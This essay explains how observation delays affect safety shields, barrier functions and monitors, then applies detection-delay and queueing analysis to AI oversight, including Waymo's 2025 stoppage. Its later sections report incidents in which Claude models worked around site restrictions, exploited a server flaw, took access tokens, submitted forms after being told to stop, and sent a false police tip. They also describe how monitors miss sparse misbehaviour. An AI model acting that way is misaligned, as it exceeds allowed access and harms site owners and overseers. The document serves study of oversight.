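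A shield can guarantee safety from more states if it keeps a longer record of past actions. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proves that a shield that stores only the last $\mu$ of the $\delta$ actions can guarantee safety only from states at least $\delta - \mu + 1$ steps away from an unsafe state. With a delay of three steps and no memory, the minimum distance is four steps. With a full record, it is one step, which every state in the remaining set already satisfies.

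### The longest delay that a state can bear

The controllability of a state is the longest delay at which the state still counts as safe, provided that suitable actions have been taken since the reading. The term has a different meaning elsewhere in control theory. Controllability can differ from one state to the next, unlike a delay margin, which describes a whole feedback loop.

Cano Córdoba illustrates the effect of delay with a robot on a grid 7 squares wide and 9 high. The robot and the environment take turns. The robot moves one square or stays put, then the environment moves it by up to one square. The robot must never enter the squares (4,4) and (6,7). If a reading shows it at (5,5), between the two, and the reading is three steps old, the environment may since have pushed it up to three squares in any direction. To be safe, the robot's own three moves must have taken it to a position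 at least four squares from both forbidden ones. The nearest such position is four moves away, so three moves cannot guarantee safety. With a delay of two steps, the robot can still avoid both squares, so the controllability of (5,5) is 2.

Distance from danger is a poor substitute for this calculation. Cano Córdoba proves that a state can be arbitrarily many steps from danger and still be unable to tolerate a given delay. Conversely, if the environment has only one possible move in each state, any safe state, even one right next to danger, can tolerate any delay, because delay does not put a shield with a full record at a disadvantage. Delay is similarly harmless to a learning agent in a process without randomness.

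### Shields in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, after modifying its standard automated driver to be more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The shield controlled one car and received observations of the other 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds late. It had to prevent a collision however the other driver braked or accelerated. The model had about 1.1 million states, and computing the shield took 1.5 seconds with no observation delay and 167 seconds with a 1.5-second delay.

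The shielded car never collided in any of the dangerous situations tested. Without delay, it braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and then switched between braking and driving on, because the shield allowed for a worst case that often didn't happen. In a second scenario with pedestrians, the shield also braked earlier as the delay grew, and the car never broke the safety rule. The paper gives no collision rate for the same driver without a shield, so these tests support the guarantee but don't show how many accidents the shield prevented.

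The researchers measured interference in a much simpler setting, a grid where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The shield replaced unsafe moves with safe ones that kept the robot as far from danger as possible. Each figure is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

| Delay | Interventions by the shield | Treasures collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 42.5 |
| 1 step | 108 | 34.3 |
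| 2 steps | 114 | 31.5 |
| 3 steps | 122 | 26.8 |

Three steps of delay raised the number of interventions by a third and reduced the treasures the robot collected by 37%. Half of that reduction came with the first step of delay. A version that chose replacement moves by controllability instead of distance gave similar results, since the two rules usually led to the same move.

Cano Córdoba's thesis adds a shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. With this shield, the robot collected more treasures (50.1 without delay, 30.2 with a three-step delay), although the shield intervened more often. Cano and colleagues have since extended shields to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Their shield has to store several past positions, but they solve a game in which the latest position is up to date.

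### Keeping every possible state

When readings are missing, a monitor can keep a set of every state consistent with the readings so far. At each step, it uses the model to project these states forward under every disturbance the model allows, so the set grows. When a reading arrives, the monitor removes the states that contradict that reading. It permits an action only if the action is safe for every state in the set. A worst-case guarantee needs a set with a definite boundary like this one, which a Kalman filter's estimate lacks.

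Suppose a sensor locates a pedestrian to within half a metre every half second, and the pedestrian can walk at most a metre in that time. If at most two readings can go missing in a row, the longest gap between readings is 1.5 seconds, and the pedestrian is never more than 3.5 metres from the last reported position. A monitor that keeps the car outside that distance is safe through any gap of up to 1.5 seconds.

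Hassaan, Shen and Yong (2021), in *Path-Dependent Controller and Estimator Synthesis with Robustness to Delayed and Missing Data*, specify the allowed faults more precisely, by listing the patterns in which readings may be late or missing. Their estimators and controllers guarantee that an error that starts within a given bound returns to it by the end of a fixed period and never exceeds a second, larger bound during that period. In a cruise-control example, losing one reading in six raises the larger bound by at most 15%. For a chemical reactor with readings up to two steps late, it roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.69. The errors stayed within the guaranteed bounds in all 50 simulated runs, while those of a Kalman filter adapted for delays went far outside them.

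These guarantees only bound the error, so a designer still has to leave that much room between the machine and anything it could hit. They also cover only the listed patterns, which in the cruise-control example do not include a second loss within the same six steps.

The same method works for false readings. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers attacks that prevent the software from working out the true state. In the earlier example of a robot with a speed sensor and two position sensors that disagree, there is no way to tell which position is right. But the speed is the same in either case, so the paper's conditions imply that a monitor can still enforce a speed limit under any attack on one sensor. To keep the robot away from a wall, the monitor would have to permit only moves that are safe from both positions.

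### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Listing states is impractical for a machine with many continuous variables. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead, a function $h$ of the state that is positive or zero when the state is safe. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a simple form of the rule that every action must satisfy:

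$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$$

With $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, $h$ can shrink towards zero but never pass it. If $h$ is a robot's distance to a wall and $\gamma$ is 0.2, a robot 10 metres away may move at most 2 metres closer in the next step, then 1.6, and so on. A safety filter changes the agent's proposed command as little as possible to satisfy the rule.

Now suppose the measured distance can be wrong by up to a metre. At a reading of 10 metres, the wall could be only 9 metres away, so the robot can move up to 1.8 metres. At a reading of 1 metre, it must not move any closer. A late reading also requires predicting the current state. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) handles commands that take effect late by checking the rule at the predicted state, with an extra term for prediction errors.

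Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out a margin for continuous systems whose state estimate $\hat{x}$ comes from something like a camera and a neural network. In simplified form, a command $u$ must satisfy

$$\dot{h}(\hat{x},u) + \alpha\,h(\hat{x}) \ge \varepsilon\,(c_1 + c_2\|u\|)$$

The left side is the ordinary rule, evaluated as if the estimate were correct. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error in the estimate, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how much the left side can change when the state is slightly different. The margin grows with the size of the command because an error in the estimate also makes the command's effect uncertain. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the rule. Dean and colleagues note that in that case engineers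 often let the filter break the rule at a penalty, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several such filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle. Each filter controlled 1,000 flights at each level of error.

| Filter | Collisions, error level 0.1 | Collisions, error level 0.3 | Timed out, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
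|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.6 ms |
| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45 ms |
| Mixed method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 ms |

The fixed margins failed when the error exceeded them. The filter that required safety for every possible state avoided collisions but sometimes got stuck, because when some possible positions require passing the obstacle on the left and others on the right, no single command works for all of them. In a simpler two-dimensional test, this problem made reaching the goal much slower.

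Rober and colleagues propose a mixed method that assumes the worst possible state when calculating what will happen without control, but uses the estimated state to calculate the effect of the command, so it picks a side. The software can then check the chosen command, and if it passes, the safety condition holds for the true state. The learned margin comes from a neural network trained first to imitate the mixed method and then in simulation to be less cautious. It had a perfect record and added almost no computing time, but it has no formal guarantee.

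They also tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18% and whose position estimate was also off by 15 centimetres to one side. The robot avoided the obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with an ordinary barrier function and in all 10 with the learned margin. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary one by chance about one time in ten, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

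### Monitors that learn how risky a situation is

All these methods need a model, which the designer may not know. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn one from simulated runs. In its main example, an automated aircraft approaches a runway while noisy sensors report the positions of vehicles moving on the ground. The monitor uses the reports so far to estimate the probability of a collision within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if that probability is above a threshold.

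The method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how likely the system is to move from one hidden state to another and how likely each sensor reading is in each state. With limited data, these probabilities are uncertain, so the software learns a range for each. If the estimated chance that a waiting vehicle enters the runway is 10% to 30%, the monitor uses whichever value in that range gives the highest risk. The ranges narrow as more data arrive, and the software collects extra runs of the situations where they are still wide.

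Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor, which sees the same sensor reports but knows the true probabilities. Even the ideal monitor misses dangers that the reports don't reveal. The table shows error rates on one version of the airport task, averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. So many dangers go unreported because the average includes thresholds so high that a monitor hardly ever raises an alarm.

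| Monitor | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Learned model with ranges | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression, without a model | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Neural network, without a model | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The learned monitor performed close to the ideal one but was slightly more prone to raise an alarm. In a task with two robots, a model that learned a single value for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the model that used ranges almost never did.

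But the monitor is certain to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. The ranges are guaranteed to converge on those probabilities only if the learning method has unlimited data and the right list of states. In a test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor underestimated some risks when the researchers left out some of the variables that describe the state. Learning didn't finish within 12 hours on the largest airport model, and every method's estimates were far from the ideal on the second largest.

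### How the guarantees fail

The weakest assumption is often the limit on consecutive lost readings, because random losses eventually exceed any limit. On a channel that loses 10% of readings at random, the pedestrian monitor, which allows for two losses in a row, would lose its guarantee about every nine minutes. If it allowed for five, this would happen about every six days, but the monitor would have to keep the car out of the 6.5 metres on either side of the pedestrian's last reported position. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) instead guarantees a minimum probability that the system stays safe for a fixed length of time.

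Measurement errors can also exceed their assumed bound. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that measurement-robust barrier functions assume a fixed bound on perception errors, and proposes a filter that adapts when measurements differ from the training data. Even with a correct bound, the guarantee covers only what the designer put into $h$. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can satisfy its constraint while another part of the system's state grows without limit.

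Shields also depend on their model. For the driving tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. The car still occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action, because the model rounded positions and speeds. No violation followed, but Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined when reality differs from the model.

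Making the model more pessimistic reduces that risk but also blocks more useful actions. One compromise is a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the chance of staying safe afterwards is at least, say, 0.9 times that of the safest available action. Cano Córdoba shows that this rule guarantees little about long-run safety. Suppose waiting is almost perfectly safe, while another action has a 10% chance of causing harm and otherwise changes nothing. The shield permits the riskier action every time, so an agent that takes it 20 times has an 88% chance of causing harm.

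### What makes a fallback safe

When a monitor can no longer rely on its observations, it needs a fallback, and the safety guarantee has to cover that fallback. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined a margin for measurement error with backup sets and tested the result on a Segway with a stereo camera. A backup set starts with a few states where a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe, then adds every state from which that controller can safely reach them. As long as the machine stays within this larger set, the monitor can safely fall back on the simple controller.

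The time a monitor takes to decide adds to the delay. If readings are due every half second and the monitor brakes only after two go missing, an obstacle may have appeared up to a second earlier. The car, moving at 10 m/s, can travel 10 metres in that second, so it needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10. The monitor must therefore keep 20 metres clear even while everything seems normal.

The fallback must not rely on the observation that has failed. A car can brake in a straight line without a camera, but it usually needs one to steer onto the hard shoulder. The fallback should also end in a state where the machine can safely remain, because nobody knows when the readings will return. Ingenuity's flight without its camera and the Airbus software's hold were both safe only briefly.

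Whether a safe fallback state exists depends partly on what counts as unsafe. In the driving tests with pedestrians, a car broke the rule only if it came within 5 metres of someone in its path while moving faster than 2 m/s. If any contact had counted, no shield could have guaranteed safety, since a pedestrian can always walk into a stationary car. Under the rule used, stopping is a valid fallback for one car, but it may not be if every car on the street stops at once.

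## What does slow or intermittent oversight cost?

A self-driving car that stops because it detects that its observations are unreliable may need a person to tell it how to continue, and it blocks the road until someone responds. The people and programs that oversee AI systems are also part of a feedback loop, but the delays in that loop can last weeks or months.

### Detection, reporting and response

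The time from a fault to its remedy has three parts. Detection lasts until a person or program recognises that something is wrong. Reporting lasts until the news reaches someone who can act on it, and response lasts until that person has stopped the harm. If a faulty agent takes $r$ harmful actions per hour, then

$$\text{harmful actions} = r\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{respond}})$$

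An hour saved in any of the three has the same effect, so it makes sense to start with the longest.

In one recent case, detection took much longer than reporting. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered this and stopped the testing process on 28 September, then told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days and reporting another nine. The police called the delay unacceptable, but telling them on the day of discovery would have shortened it only from 81 days to 72.

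### How quickly a monitor can be sure

Some faults are obvious from a single action. Others only make suspicious actions more common, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence to detect them. The theory of quickest change detection describes how fast it can do this without raising too many false alarms.

Suppose a checker flags 1% of an agent's actions when the agent works normally and 8% after something has gone wrong. A single flag proves little. The standard method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score:

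1. After each check, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is with the fault than without it. A flag adds $\ln(0.08/0.01) = 2.08$, and an action without a flag adds $\ln(0.92/0.99) = -0.07$.
2. If the score falls below zero, it goes back to zero, so a long good record can't hide a new fault.
3. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

While the agent works normally, the score keeps drifting back to zero. After the fault, it rises by about 0.1 per check on average. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between the checker's results with and without the fault, measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ keeps false alarms at least $\gamma$ checks apart on average. The expected delay is therefore roughly

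$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, no other rule has a substantially shorter worst-case delay.

With 0.1 nats per check and one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the delay is about 92 checks. If the monitor checks only one action in ten, the agent takes about 920 actions before the alarm. (A limit of one false alarm per 10,000 *actions* would permit a lower threshold, and the delay would be about 690 actions.)

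Tolerating ten times as many false alarms shortens detection by only 23 checks, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the number of false alarms. Doubling the information per check shortens it by 46. The timing of the checks also matters. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a team could do the same number of checks by reviewing every action on one day in ten. A fault would then usually begin on a day without a review, and the agent would take an average of more than 4,000 actions between the start of the fault and the alarm.

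Many copies of the same model can share a fault. A monitor that pools the checks on 1,000 copies reaches 92 checks in a thousandth of the time, but the copies still take about 920 actions in total. If only one copy is faulty, pooling makes detection worse, because normal results from the other 999 outweigh the evidence from the faulty one. In that case, the monitor needs a separate score for each copy.

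### What a real monitor's error rates imply

Anthropic runs a monitor called self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation immediately after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment finds 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The true detection rate could be lower, since the expensive classifier can also miss harmful conversations.

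The next table applies the CUSUM formula to these rates. It assumes that all of a user's conversations are harmless at first, that some share then becomes harmful, and that the monitor is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 conversations.

| Share that becomes harmful | Share flagged | Nats per conversation | Conversations until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 3.07 | 3 |
| One in 10 | 8.7% | 0.11 | 81 |
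| One in 100 | 1.8% | 0.0024 | 3,800 |

When the harmful share falls from one in 10 to one in 100, the delay grows almost fiftyfold. Evidence this sparse is useful only if the monitor can store it. For many of Anthropic's business customers, automated systems used to analyse each exchange and then discard it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), Anthropic ended this for its most capable models and began to keep data for 30 days, because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts. In CUSUM terms, discarding each exchange resets the score to zero. Anthropic did not argue that 30 days is the right period, and it may be too short for rarely used systems. An agent that performs two tasks a day provides only 60 checks in that time.

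No amount of storage helps with a single harmful act, such as the false tip. A monitor that checks one action in ten has a 10% chance of checking that act, and does so only after the act is done. If the agent repeats the act, the monitor's chance of checking at least one instance reaches 41% after five instances and 90% after 22.

### When nobody can read all the alarms

Someone still has to review a monitor's alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with the error rates above would flag 78 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so 93% of its flags would be false. Flags from self-assessment go to offline review and don't block anything by themselves. Under a scheme that Anthropic introduced in September 2026, large customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. The alerts then go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Help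 Net Security points out that the customer therefore has to provide staff to review them.

Faster detection can make this queue longer. Suppose a monitor makes 100,000 checks a day and a reviewer can handle 48 alarms a day. At one false alarm per 10,000 checks, 10 arrive each day. Allowing one per 1,000 speeds up detection by the 23 checks calculated earlier, but it raises the number of false alarms to 100 a day, so the backlog grows by 52 a day. After a week, a new alarm waits more than seven days. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

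### The Waymo stoppage in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo driverless taxis appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. The problem was detected immediately because the cars sent requests for help, and the delay came later.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a confirmation check before they proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and late responses added to the congestion.

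Waymo does not give the number of requests or the waiting times, but an invented example shows how fast such a backlog grows. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. A power cut raises this to 15 for half an hour:

- The backlog grows by 5 a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.
- When requests return to 5 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the backlog.
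- If the traffic jam makes each request take twice as long to answer, staff can handle only 5 a minute. The backlog then never clears, even at the normal rate.

The staffing would have been generous if cars needed help independently of each other. With 1,000 cars that each need help 1% of the time, an average of 10 need it at once, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.2% of the time. But a power cut gives many cars the same problem at once, so their needs are no longer independent. Lost readings do more harm when they come in bursts for a similar reason.

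Waiting for confirmation is sensible when one car briefly holds up a few others, but a waiting fleet can block the streets that the cars need to clear the jam. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the taxis were blocking other taxis. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is hard to arrange if the software treats each car as independent. If staff handle requests in order of arrival, they could spend their time on cars that have no room to move.

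Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested three possible causes: lost communications, cars rejecting advice, or poor management of requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Waymo's account supports the last, though it doesn't rule out that the others contributed. Smith also argues that the industry's standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stopping state. Under that standard, a person must be ready to take over a level 3 car, while a level 4 car provides its own fallback. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't pause arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4.

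During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began to send all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of confirmation requests rather than the time taken to answer them. It also gives each car an observation that it lacked, which makes a dark traffic light much easier to interpret. But each request that a car no longer makes is one fewer chance for a person to catch its mistake.

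### Anthropic's report of unintended actions

The false police tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 in which its models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Another took access tokens from a local government's map and used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged the real-world impact minimal.

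Some cases with consequences for outsiders were ordinary observation faults, in which the model apparently acted on a wrong estimate of the state it was in. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to stop before submitting a form, submitted it several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would appear first.

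The police tip had a different cause. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. That safeguard worked immediately and without Anthropic's monitoring, but it didn't shorten the detection delay. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police looked for the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

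Anthropic had earlier disclosed three incidents in cybersecurity tests, the first of which occurred in April. Its staff began to review transcripts on 23 July, so the first incident went undetected for at least twelve weeks. They stopped all such tests that same day. The models in those tests had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses for released models.

Late discovery also makes the response more disruptive, because nobody knows at first how far the problem extends. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the July disclosures and briefly paused its own. The company also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring when most training had resumed.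 In October it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It dropped some public tests and moved others offline.

On the day the October report came out, the US government told AI companies to remedy such incidents and notify those affected, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

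### Blocking an action before it happens

Acting before the harm occurs is the surest way to shorten the whole sequence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By October, Anthropic had similar measures in most evaluations and internal uses of its frontier models. When Anthropic tested these measures on the cases in the October report, they blocked every one. This test was necessary but easy, since Anthropic already knew about those cases.

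Blocking an action in real time requires much stronger evidence than reviewing it later, because the monitor must decide from that action and what led up to it. If a checker flagged 1% of harmless actions and the harness blocked each one, a harmless 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of being interrupted. Real-time blocking therefore suits behaviour that is rarely innocent, such as probing the boundaries of a test environment. Slower review can look for patterns that no single action reveals.

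Partnership on AI proposes that the amount of real-time checking an action needs should depend on its stakes, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to undo, so checks have to happen before the agent acts. An error in a sandboxed draft can wait for a weekly review. By these criteria, submitting a form to a police website called for a check in advance, even though filling in forms is routine for an agent.

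### Oversight as feedback control

These cases look like control engineering problems, and several researchers have proposed treating AI alignment as one. The main attraction is that feedback makes a perfect start unnecessary. Navigators get a rocket to Mars by measuring its course and correcting it during the flight. In the same way, developers who keep measuring a model's behaviour as it learns could correct errors they didn't foresee. A controller can also be much simpler than the process it controls, which matters if people have to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

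Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that much alignment research consists of hard-to-generalise observations about particular models, and that formal control theory could provide guarantees and a common language. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to regulation, each with its own measurements and ways to intervene. Corrections have to pass between layers; for example, a harm that appears in society may require a change in the training data.

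In control theory, correcting errors too aggressively from delayed measurements can make a system unstable. Suppose a developer adjusts how cautious a model is, removing a fraction $k$ of the measured error each week, but the measurements are six weeks old. If caution responded to these corrections as temperature does in the original server room, the loop would be stable only if $6k < \pi/2$, or $k$ below 0.26. A developer who tried to remove half the error each week would swing between a model that refuses too much and one that permits too much, with the error growing each time. Developers can pause training while they wait for measurements, which they can't do with a warming room. Anthropic lost weeks of work when it did this. Models already in use keep acting while developers wait, unless somebody withdraws them.

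An agent may also change the controller itself. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, distinguish five levels of authority for an AI agent in a control loop:

| Level | What the agent may change while running | Added source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: it follows a fixed policy | Sensing and computing |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's parameters | Inference and adaptation |
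| 3 | Which tool or control strategy to use | Choosing and switching |
| 4 | How the parts of the system connect | Running the new chain of tools |
| 5 | The goal | Replanning |

Each level keeps the delays of those below it. Engineers have long known how to keep a loop stable when only one thing in it changes, and changes slowly enough. Eslami and Yu show that changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and they derive conditions that link the speed of adaptation, the frequency of switching and the delay. This suggests that an agent allowed to change its own parameters shouldn't automatically be allowed to switch strategies at the same time, even if each permission passed its own test.

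Control theory only partly carries over to AI systems. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, point out that control methods rely on explicit equations, whereas a neural network's behaviour is implicit in its learned parameters. Even "stability" often means something different in AI research, such as performance that holds up when the data change. Ullrich and colleagues want to redefine such concepts for AI systems before using them. One method that transfers more easily is to hand over to a conventional controller when a safety threshold is crossed, but this restricts what the AI can do.

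### A controller is only as good as its measurement

A more basic objection is that feedback corrects only what somebody measures. Perrier illustrates the control approach with a toy model of training, in which $w_t$ is the list of a network's parameters at step $t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the training update, $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise, and $y_t$ is a single safety score that the developer wants to keep near a target. The score depends on one weighted combination of the parameters, given by $c$, which a controller can hold steady. But a network with a billion parameters can also change in 999,999,999 other independent directions without affecting the average score, and in this model further readings of the same score never reveal those changes. Random changes accumulate in these directions as errors do in a filter that receives no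 readings. The developer can inspect the parameters, but only the score measures whether the behaviour is acceptable, so the network can get worse in some way that nobody tests even while the score is perfectly controlled. More kinds of test would cover more directions, and real behaviour may depend on far fewer directions than there are parameters.

Measurements can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software setting, intended for internal use, that switched off Anthropic's blocking of dangerous requests for about 50,000 contract workers. The same setting switched off logging, so reviewers received no record of conversations that would otherwise have been flagged. The fault was silent because an empty review queue looks normal, and only the raw transcripts could show what the reviewers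 had missed. Regularly sending a harmless test case through the whole chain would have exposed the fault.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built a mathematical model of whether oversight can keep up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The model divides that work into a cooperative part, which helps keep future systems under oversight, and an uncooperative part, which makes them harder to oversee or correct. Cooperative work accidentally produces some uncooperative work, and developers detect and repair part of it. With the researchers' central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the somewhat arbitrary 10% level that they treat as high risk. It would fall just below 10% if detection and repair were three to six times as effective, or if the accidental production were half as large.

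These figures depend on rough guesses, and the model treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in later systems, which the researchers say isn't true today. The model's results about timing and measurement are more useful here. In a typical failing run, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest runs, this takes about five months. If oversight takes three months to detect a problem, more than half of those five months would pass before anyone began to respond.

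In the same model, observed misbehaviour usually rises when actual misbehaviour does, so it gives some warning. But for every run that ends well, another looks almost the same to the overseers and ends badly. Developers' tests have the same weakness. In a later analysis of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

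Repeating an audit later with better tools can show how much the original missed. Suppose an audit found misbehaviour in 2% of a model's tasks, and a newer audit of the same model finds it in 5%. The original then caught at most 40% of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI found signs of this pattern in Anthropic's published reports on its models, where newer audits found more misbehaviour in unchanged models. This comparison comes too late to help with the old model, but it gives an estimate of how much to distrust a reassuring result for the next one. It works only if developers keep the old models, records of how people used them, and the old tests.
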